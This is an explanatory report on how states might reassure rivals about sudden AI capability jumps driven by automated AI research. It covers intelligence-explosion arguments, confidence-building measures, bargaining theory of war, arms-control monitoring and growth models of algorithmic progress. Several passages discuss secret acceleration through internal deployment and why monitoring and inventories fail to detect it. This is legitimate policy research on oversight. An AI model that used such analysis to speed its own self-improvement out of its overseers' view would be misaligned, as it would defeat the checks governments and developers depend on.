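# Reassuring rival states about sudden capability jumps from automated AI research

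## What rival states fear and what reassurance would have to show

If a state is developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), its rivals may fear that its systems will improve very suddenly. Reassuring them depends on what the state could show them and how much of it they could check. A capability jump is a large improvement in a state's AI systems over weeks or months, too fast for a rival to notice and respond. The main worry is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of producing better ones. The United States and China have the most at stake, and private companies do much of the research in both countries.

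The main fear is military. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state could turn a modest lead in military research and development (R&D) into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that this prospect could give rivals a reason to take or threaten pre-emptive action. On this argument, a government might act against a rival that has made no jump and plans none, because it cannot rule one out. The group, which includes senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American companies trying to automate AI research, treats all of this as uncertain. AI systems might surpass people in cyber operations or mathematics long before they do so generally, and capabilities might spread between countries quickly enough to keep any lead small.

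### How AI systems get better

Developers improve AI systems with compute, data, algorithms and experiments. Compute is the computing power of specialised chips. During training, the chips run a model on an enormous number of examples, called data, and gradually adjust its internal settings to improve its answers. Developers long relied on internet text and demonstrations by human experts for this data. For mathematics and coding, they now also use material that models generate. The model attempts a problem, a program checks whether the attempt worked, and developers use the result in further training.

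Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system. A better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips, a gain researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Nobody can reliably tell on paper which new method will deliver it, so researchers try a change on a small model, measure the effect, and estimate whether it will hold at full size. These experiments run on research compute, the part of an organisation's compute that goes to experiments and research agents rather than final training runs or serving customers.

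These ingredients improve at very different speeds. Better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately. Software progress still faces some delays, since a large training run can take three months or more. But developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run, and nobody knows how much they can gain this way without another one.

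### Automated research and internal deployment

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out all four activities while people mostly check the output. AI systems already do a large and growing share of the coding.

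Companies usually put a new model to work on their own research before they release it to the public. This practice, called internal deployment, explains much of why the subject worries governments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government and universities. The participants disagreed about a great deal but broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible. The paper describes a "major strategic surprise" in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. It also says that faster research could widen the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one.

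### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind this scenario in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before the technology existed. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

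The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the reasoning out as premises:

1. There will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI far beyond it, roughly as far above the best human mind as that mind is above a mouse's.
3. So there will be AI of that far higher kind.

Good's thought about machine designers supports the second premise. It also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared across systems, which Chalmers says is open to question. The conclusion holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention as possible obstacles. Disinclination and prevention are choices governments could make, and they could try to make them jointly through an agreement to limit self-improvement.

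Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his argument gives no timetable. Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human-level AI. The timetable matters greatly to a rival state, which could respond to an ascent over thirty years but might not have time to respond to one over thirty weeks. A related argument, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, addresses speed. Suppose that machines that design computers need two years to double computer speed, and that they run on the computers they design. The next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has grown without limit. The sum is not a forecast, because infinite speed is physically impossible and real chips need factories. But it shows how a process that shortens its own cycle can seem slow for years and then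 move very fast.

The version now under discussion relies on better software rather than faster chips. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems add to the effective research workforce, which produces better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its result, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it by its mechanism, in which each generation of AI develops the next one faster and better, so that capabilities grow exponentially. The difference could matter to anyone drafting an agreement, because a state might have the loop running without yet seeing years of progress in months.

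The loop could slow down because problems get harder once researchers have found the easy improvements, compute or data runs short, some tasks resist automation, or processes such as training runs take time. Participants in the Georgetown workshop split between those who expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and those who expected a plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence would settle the disagreement, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. Experts can disagree, for example, about whether an obstacle is a lasting bottleneck or a software fault that someone will fix next year. This makes reassurance harder, because when specialists interpret the same facts in opposite ways, a nervous government can easily choose the alarming interpretation.

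### Holdings, speed and changes in speed

A government that watches a rival's AI programme might want to know how many chips the rival has, and which data centres and models. It might also want to know how fast those models are improving, and whether that pace could suddenly rise. Two countries with the same chips and equally good models may be improving at different rates, and a rate that has held steady for two years may be a poor guide to the month after AI systems take over most of the research.

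If automated research made AI progress ten times faster, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. If a state with a six-month lead worked at that speed for half a year while its rival continued at today's pace, it would finish five years ahead, measured in today's progress. An accurate inventory taken at the start of that half-year would have shown the two states only six months apart.

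A rival state that fears a capability jump is worried about how fast another state's AI research is moving and whether it will speed up. Even an honest declaration of what that state has now would not address either worry. To reassure its rival, the state would have to give it reason to believe that research will not accelerate sharply, or that there would be warning if it did. The rival would need a way to check this, and the state providing the evidence would want to keep its methods secret. For example, a company that published its latest algorithm to prove how small the gain was would also give that gain to the rival.

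### What the Cold War measures did

States have tried to calm fears of sudden action before, often through confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications, visits and hotlines that reduce mistrust without amounting to binding arms control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace their history in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. Both accepted that war might come but wanted to be sure it would not start by accident. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and set up regular consultations.

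The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) formalised the concept in its 1975 *Helsinki Final Act*. The participating states saw a danger of misunderstanding or miscalculating military activities when they "lack clear and timely information". They agreed to notify one another of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible for exercises arranged at shorter notice. Each notice would give the exercise's purpose, area and expected dates, and the types and numbers of forces involved. States would also invite foreign observers on a voluntary basis, and the host would decide how many could come and under what conditions.

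Smaller European countries had pressed for these provisions, which a US government paper now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called "modest but significant". NATO complied well at first. In January 1976 the British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament that the allies had already given notice of seven exercises, including all those above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). His answer is evidence that NATO sent the notices, but it is harder to establish whether they made anyone in Moscow less afraid.

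A Helsinki notice could describe a military exercise three weeks ahead because exercises are slow, visible and countable. An observer can judge whether an exercise roughly matches its announcement, and a force of 25,000 soldiers cannot grow to 250,000 in an afternoon. Automated research has no such obvious unit to count, and copies of a research agent can multiply as fast as the available chips allow.

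The measures also do not always work when states need them. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Agreements along the disputed border between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, although both sides generally kept to a rule against firearms. Horowitz and Scharre think the rule probably reduced the number of deaths.

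### The measures proposed for AI in 2023

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop to adapt this tradition to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists seven measures. The right-hand column below sorts them by how they bear on rivals' fears of sudden capability jumps.

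| Measure | What the other side could learn | Period it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Who or what caused an incident, and where the red lines lie | The crisis itself |
| Incident sharing | Failures, near misses and unexpected model behaviour | The past |
| Model, transparency and system cards | A model's intended uses, its limits and its safety-test results | The present |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Whether an AI system produced a given image, recording or text | The present |
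| Collaborative red teaming | What a model does when testers try to provoke harm | The present |
| Table-top exercises | How others would respond to an imagined emergency | A hypothetical future |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | The tests and examples that developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests | The present |

None of the seven measures would show how fast a country's AI will improve. Table-top exercises come nearest, since they would let officials rehearse a capability jump. But the officials would learn about one another's emergency procedures, not about the pace of research. System cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, cover finished systems. Outsiders also have trouble confirming their contents, and Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

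The gap is partly deliberate. The authors see safety research and performance research as separate enough that companies can share the former while holding back the latter, and they count this as an advantage because it lets competitors cooperate. This is sensible for the dangers the workshop had in mind, such as accidents and misread signals, but it withholds the performance research that a rival worried about speed would need to see. In 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues go further and suggest that countries combine incident sharing with norms for reporting early-warning indicators of an intelligence explosion.

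### Who holds the facts

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI, a contrast that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. The United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024, but most of the facts that would reassure either side are held by companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments cannot vouch for facts they do not have, a concern that Shoker and colleagues recorded in 2023. Reporting laws since then either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

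To a rival state, an AI company may also look closely tied to its own government. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. In the same month, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. An official in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether a promise by either the company or Washington would bind the other.

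Three proposals address speed directly. Under disclosures about AI research agents, companies would report to their own government, or through it to a rival, how much of their research AI systems carry out and how they use unreleased models. Limits on recursive self-improvement would restrict how far or how fast AI systems may improve their successors. Anthropic endorsed a related idea in June 2026, the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American. Caps on research compute would limit the chips that a developer may devote to automated research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to track this quantity but do not propose a ceiling.

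Disclosure fits the tradition of confidence-building. Limits and caps are closer to arms control, because a state would give something up. They also differ from the more familiar idea of restricting the size of new training runs, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) offers as one way for countries to ease the pressure to race. A rule about the largest runs could leave untouched the thousands of smaller experiments in which human or AI researchers look for gains in algorithmic efficiency.

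## Why declaring present holdings does not settle fears about the future

The easiest thing for a state to offer a worried rival is an inventory of its chips, data centres and models that inspectors could check by counting. This stock-based declaration describes what the state holds now. Whether it would make the rival less afraid depends on why states act on fears about the future, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of that.

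### War as a failed bargain

War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of whatever two states are fighting over would leave both better off than war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

One problem is secrecy. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because its leaders thought Japan too weak to dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, and Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region. But Japan could not easily correct Russia's mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

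The other reason is that a government cannot always bind its own future conduct. No court can hold it to a promise, so a deal that suits both sides today may fail because one side will have the power and the motive to break it later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause war even between states that agree on exactly how strong each one is.

An inventory can remedy secrecy, but it does nothing to solve a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that better information can even make war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what would satisfy Hitler. As the uncertainty cleared, British leaders concluded that nothing they were willing to concede would be enough.

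### A rising state and a declining state

In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.8 in the second. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize from then on. Neither state discounts the future, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by d. As in Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, and the declining state accepts them or fights.

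If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 2, so it can expect 1.4 − d. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period it would win a war with probability only 0.2, so fighting then would be worth 0.2 − d, and the rising state need not offer more than that. Peace therefore gives the declining state at most 1.2 − d.

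For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.2 more than peace, even though the rising state has already conceded everything it can in the first period. The damage from war, d, cancels out because it lowers the declining state's payoff equally either way, directly if it fights now or through a worse bargain if it waits. This stops being true once d passes 0.2, because the declining state's second-period share is then zero and cannot fall further. From that point peace is worth 1, and fighting is no longer better than peace when d reaches 0.4.

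Suppose inspectors arrive in the first period and accurately count forces that give the rising state a 0.3 chance of winning, as the declining state already believed. If that chance were going to stay at 0.3, the two could split the prize 70–30 in both periods. The declining state would get 1.4, more than the 1.4 − d it would get by fighting, so neither state would have a reason to fight. But the inspectors' report would be identical in the dangerous case, which differs only in the second period. If anything, an accurate count would confirm to the declining state that it will never again be this strong.

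The rising state would promise to keep the 70–30 split for both periods, because it would collect 0.6 in total, whereas war now would bring it 0.6 minus its own costs. But in the second period, keeping the promise would leave it with 0.3, and it could get 0.8 or more by threatening war. The declining state can work this out in advance, and it fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. It does not need to expect an attack or think its rival greedy or dishonest. In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

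Fearon's historical case is Germany's fear of growing Russian power before 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy there, so there was no point in proposing such a promise. Fearon thinks this logic made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not think it produced the First World War by itself.

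*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same reasoning to how a United States that acquires far more powerful AI than anyone else could credibly commit not to threaten other countries' survival. It could back a pledge with something valuable today, such as its national reputation or a large sum of money, but losing that may matter little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. An aggressive government could make the pledge and then break it once it had its advantage. Even a sincere promise might not last, because leaders and their aims change.

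Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the value that avoiding war would save. For patient states with a long future, if war would destroy a fraction f of everything at stake, a jump of more than f/(1 − f) in the rising state's chance of victory makes the declining state prefer to fight. That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and 50 if it would destroy a third. A rise that would cause war if it came all at once might therefore be harmless if it were spread over many periods.

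Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. In the example, the declining state loses its reason to fight if the rising state's second-period chance of winning stays at or below 0.6. The rising state therefore has to offer something that limits this future chance, or at least evidence that it will not rise to 0.8, because more evidence about its present chance of 0.3 does not help.

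### Military investments that a rival cannot see

In the example, power shifts without anyone choosing it, but *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the decision to invest, it can deter the investment by threatening to attack, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see the decision, the investing state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

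Automated AI research falls between these two cases. Someone has to decide to set thousands of research agents to work, and a rival could in principle see that decision and respond, but nobody decides how well the agents will perform. A count of chips would reveal neither the decision nor the agents' performance, because the same chips can serve customers one day and run research agents the next.

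### How monitoring can expose the monitored state

States are rarely eager to allow inspections, even if making their decisions visible would keep the peace. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. An agreement has to allow enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

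Their model shows how much access is enough. In each period, a state that has promised not to arm can secretly try to. It succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side catches it with probability τ. Leaving out discounting, the state keeps its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the extra value the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses the reward if the other side catches a failed attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes public.

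An example with invented numbers shows the effect of speed. Suppose S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.05. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the deal holds as long as monitoring would catch at least about 17% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30%, monitoring has to catch about 79% of them. Coe and Vaynman also conclude, without using numbers, that the faster and more reliably a state can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch. Monitoring is even harder when military technology resembles civilian technology. They expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and does not look like anything else.

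In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, however fast that state could arm and however slowly its rival could respond. With good enough monitoring, the rival would detect cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This protection is limited, since a rival with no deal might already be in serious danger. But the result suggests that designers of an AI agreement should worry about what inspectors would learn by accident at least as much as about the speed of the technology.

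Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because its leaders believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so a lack of evidence did not reassure them. Coe and Vaynman think the failure to resolve these doubts contributed to the 2003 war. They find the same problem between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without permission.

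In AI research the problem looks severe, because proof of how fast a company is improving can give away its methods. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, so monitoring would have to reach into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. These measures might let a rival identify which systems are weapons, but they would not show how fast research is moving, because a research agent in a company's data centre is not a military system.

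### Two states with identical chips

In an illustration with invented numbers, two states each declare 100,000 identical chips, and inspectors confirm both figures. Their software is equally good on the day of the count. After that, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year in one state and thirtyfold a year in the other, where AI systems have taken over most of the research. Effective compute is the number of chips a state would need to match its current results using the methods it had on the day of the count.

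| Months after the count | Chips in each state | Slower state's effective compute | Faster state's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 6 | 100,000 | 173,000 | 548,000 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 10 times |

If the inspectors came back at the end of the year, they would find 100,000 chips in each state and could truthfully report that nothing had changed. Yet one state would effectively be ten times as strong as the other. This example works like the two-period one, with the growth rate replacing the second-period chance of victory. How worrying it is depends on whether software could improve thirtyfold in a year without new chips, which is an open question.

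### What a chip count can still tell a rival

A verified chip count does put some limit on growth, because the number of chips restricts how many experiments a state can run and how many research agents it can operate. If both sides were confident that efficiency could not rise more than thirtyfold in a year, a verified count of 100,000 chips would guarantee that effective compute stayed at or below the equivalent of 3 million chips at current efficiency for that year. But the guarantee is only as good as the assumed maximum. If experts could not rule out a thousandfold rise, the same count would allow for the equivalent of 100 million.

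A large lead in chips can also make up for slower software. The gap in the illustration widens tenfold a year, so a slower state that began with ten times as many chips would stay ahead for a year. With twice as many, it would stay ahead for about three and a half months. A government could therefore use a chip count to work out how much time it has. But it needs both growth rates to do the sum, and an inventory leaves them out. (The calculation also assumes that each state keeps its methods secret. If they leak, the gap grows more slowly.)

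Repeated declarations can reveal some rates of change. Two chip counts a year apart show how fast a state is adding chips. If each declaration also gave the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed score on an agreed test, a rival could follow software progress as well. Growth of thirtyfold a year is about 33% a month, and threefold is about 10%, so a rival could tell the two apart from fairly frequent reports even if the measurements were rough. Such a series is a real improvement on a single inventory, but it describes the past, while the rival is worried about a change that has not happened yet. A state could also keep its best internal system out of the tests.

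### Whether the shift would be large enough

Another reply is that the logic is sound but the danger may be smaller than feared. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), an essay for the research organisation RAND, expects very advanced AI to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach different fields at different times. Discoveries would still need testing, and products would still need factories. No country would then gain mastery over another at a single moment, and a rival would have no clear threshold at which to attack. In Powell's terms, each period's shift in power would be too small to cause a breakdown.

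Nuclear weapons strengthen this reply. Fearon argues in his own essay for the 2025 collection that AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable or a defence against nuclear attack perfect. Nobody could test either under real conditions, and the other side could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. A nuclear war would also be enormously destructive. Under Powell's formula, if war would destroy half of everything at stake, even a jump from certain defeat to certain victory would not make fighting worthwhile.

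But a worried state has less drastic options than nuclear war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, which could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Mazarr doubts this would work. He argues that without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and that intelligence about AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. But he accepts that beliefs matter as much as facts, and that leaders who came to expect a sudden shift might act on that expectation.

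Uncertainty about the future can itself favour peace. The standard models assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that the older models predict too much war. The two-period example shows why. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its rival's chance of winning will stay at 0.3 or rise to 0.8. If the costs of war are small, the declining state prefers to fight only when it thinks the rise is more than 60% likely. At even odds, the rising state can still avert war by offering concessions.

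This gives imperfect reassurance some value. Evidence that moved a rival's estimate from 70% to 50% would remove its reason to fight, even if it proved nothing. Patell and Guest similarly argue that adversaries of the United States may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States is close to getting one, or that it would use one to destroy them, so modest reassurance might be enough. A declaration of present holdings could help, since states' estimates of the future start from what they know about the present. It would help least when a rival suspects a hidden decision that the declared figures would not reflect, which is the situation Debs and Monteiro consider most dangerous.

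### What a useful declaration would contain

A declaration aimed at fears of a capability jump would have to report the rate of progress. A state could, for example, report how much compute it needs to reach a fixed test score, often enough to show whether progress is speeding up. This would reveal how much its methods had improved without disclosing the methods themselves, although the state would need some way to prove that it had tested its best system.

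A declaration would also have to cover reserves, meaning whatever a state could use to speed up its research at short notice. A company that uses a tenth of its compute for research could increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips if it stopped serving customers and training new models. Reserves include unreleased models, and research agents that a company has built but not yet used on a large scale.

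A rival could use the rates and reserves together to estimate its warning time, the time between learning of an acceleration and facing a dangerous gap. Negotiators used a related idea, breakout time, in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. In the chip illustration, suppose the slower state could tolerate a gap of up to 3.2 times, which takes six months to open. If reports came every three months and took a month to check, an acceleration that began just after one report could go unnoticed for four months, leaving two months to respond. With yearly reports, the gap would have grown to more than ten times before the slower state knew about it. A government that needed three months to respond would want monthly reports, which would give it about four months.

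## How far research could accelerate without new chips

A verified chip count limits a state's progress only if its software can improve only so fast on those chips. The thirtyfold yearly improvement in the earlier illustration was invented. Economists have tried to do better with growth models, which relate the pace of AI research to the people, AI systems and compute it uses. These models usually hold hardware fixed because software can change much faster.

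### An equation for algorithmic progress

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the speed of progress with one equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. F is research effort, which combines research compute with cognitive labour (thinking by people or AI systems). The constant θ only sets the scale.

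The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well research divides among many workers. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results.

The exponent φ describes whether improvements get harder to find. For algorithms to improve by the same percentage every year, dA/dt has to rise in proportion to A. When φ is below 1 and effort stays constant, dA/dt rises more slowly than A, so percentage growth falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries have kept progress steady only by continually increasing their research effort.

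AI could supply that extra effort itself. Suppose a company builds a system that can fully replace a human researcher, and each copy takes c units of compute to run. The company's cognitive labour is then

L = H + A × K / c

where H is the number of human researchers and K is the compute available for running AI systems. A appears here because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. If the algorithms become twice as good, the company has twice as many artificial researchers without buying a chip.

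Suppose also that these artificial researchers greatly outnumber the human ones, and that labour can easily make up for a shortage of experiments. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and the speed of progress in proportion to A^(φ + λ). If φ + λ is 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under four years, much as in Solomonoff's example of computers that design computers. If φ + λ is 0.8, AI is still improving AI, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Doublings get faster only if φ + λ exceeds 1. Many researchers express the same condition as λ/(1 − φ) > 1, and call this ratio the returns to research.

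### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers need chips to run experiments, so even a million artificial researchers might achieve little without them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace research compute. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. If σ is high, the two inputs are substitutes. For instance, researchers with plenty of time could design their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. If σ is low, the inputs are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

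With equal weight on each input, research effort is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K now stands for research compute. Let both inputs start at 1, so that F is also 1, and then raise labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, F becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 2, it becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
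|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many artificial researchers a company runs. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress can then accelerate without limit only if φ is above 1. They find that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then have caused such acceleration without AI. If σ is above 1, φ + λ has to exceed 1, which is an easier condition to meet.

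When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but labour counts only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research in three areas of AI, including language models, and their central estimates were above 1. Allowing for compute, which they think accounts for about two thirds of research spending, cut these estimates to a third and put all of them below 1.

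### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily compute can substitute for labour, the more companies should have increased their compute per employee in response. The data contain 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. The companies did buy much more compute per employee, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, well into the range where an explosion is possible.

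The second calculation used the same companies but assumed that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, since smaller experiments may be of limited use. Those models have grown so much that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though each unit of compute is cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as one would expect if labour cannot replace large experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

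The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would not distort σ. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which suggests that even the 2024 figure is uncertain. They describe the earlier findings on σ as inconclusive.

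### Replies to the compute bottleneck objection

Sceptics of a software-driven explosion have often borrowed their σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. At that value, with equal weights on the two inputs, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today, even with unlimited artificial researchers. Estimates from across the economy imply maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times the current rate.

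Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these figures are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also describe the effect of hiring more factory workers, while automated research might bring smarter and faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

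Davidson also expects companies to change how they work. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms eventually find methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take years to adapt, but fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks. They could try smaller experiments, better-designed ones, and better tools around existing models all at once, and only one of these approaches would have to avoid the bottleneck.

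Davidson's most direct reply is that the supply of experiments is not really fixed, because better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If a model of a given capability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability. A sceptic can answer that experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, making near-frontier experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

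In the online discussion of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one commenter pointed out that the compute available for experiments had grown by around eight powers of ten in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If σ were low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending less and less of their budgets on chips. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple version of the objection, but thought it much weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those has not exploded.

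The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but with researchers who think ten times more slowly, the best of them no better than OpenAI's median employee. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of today's staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a devastating one. He noted that researchers at AI companies do complain of a shortage of compute, whereas the slower researchers would not.

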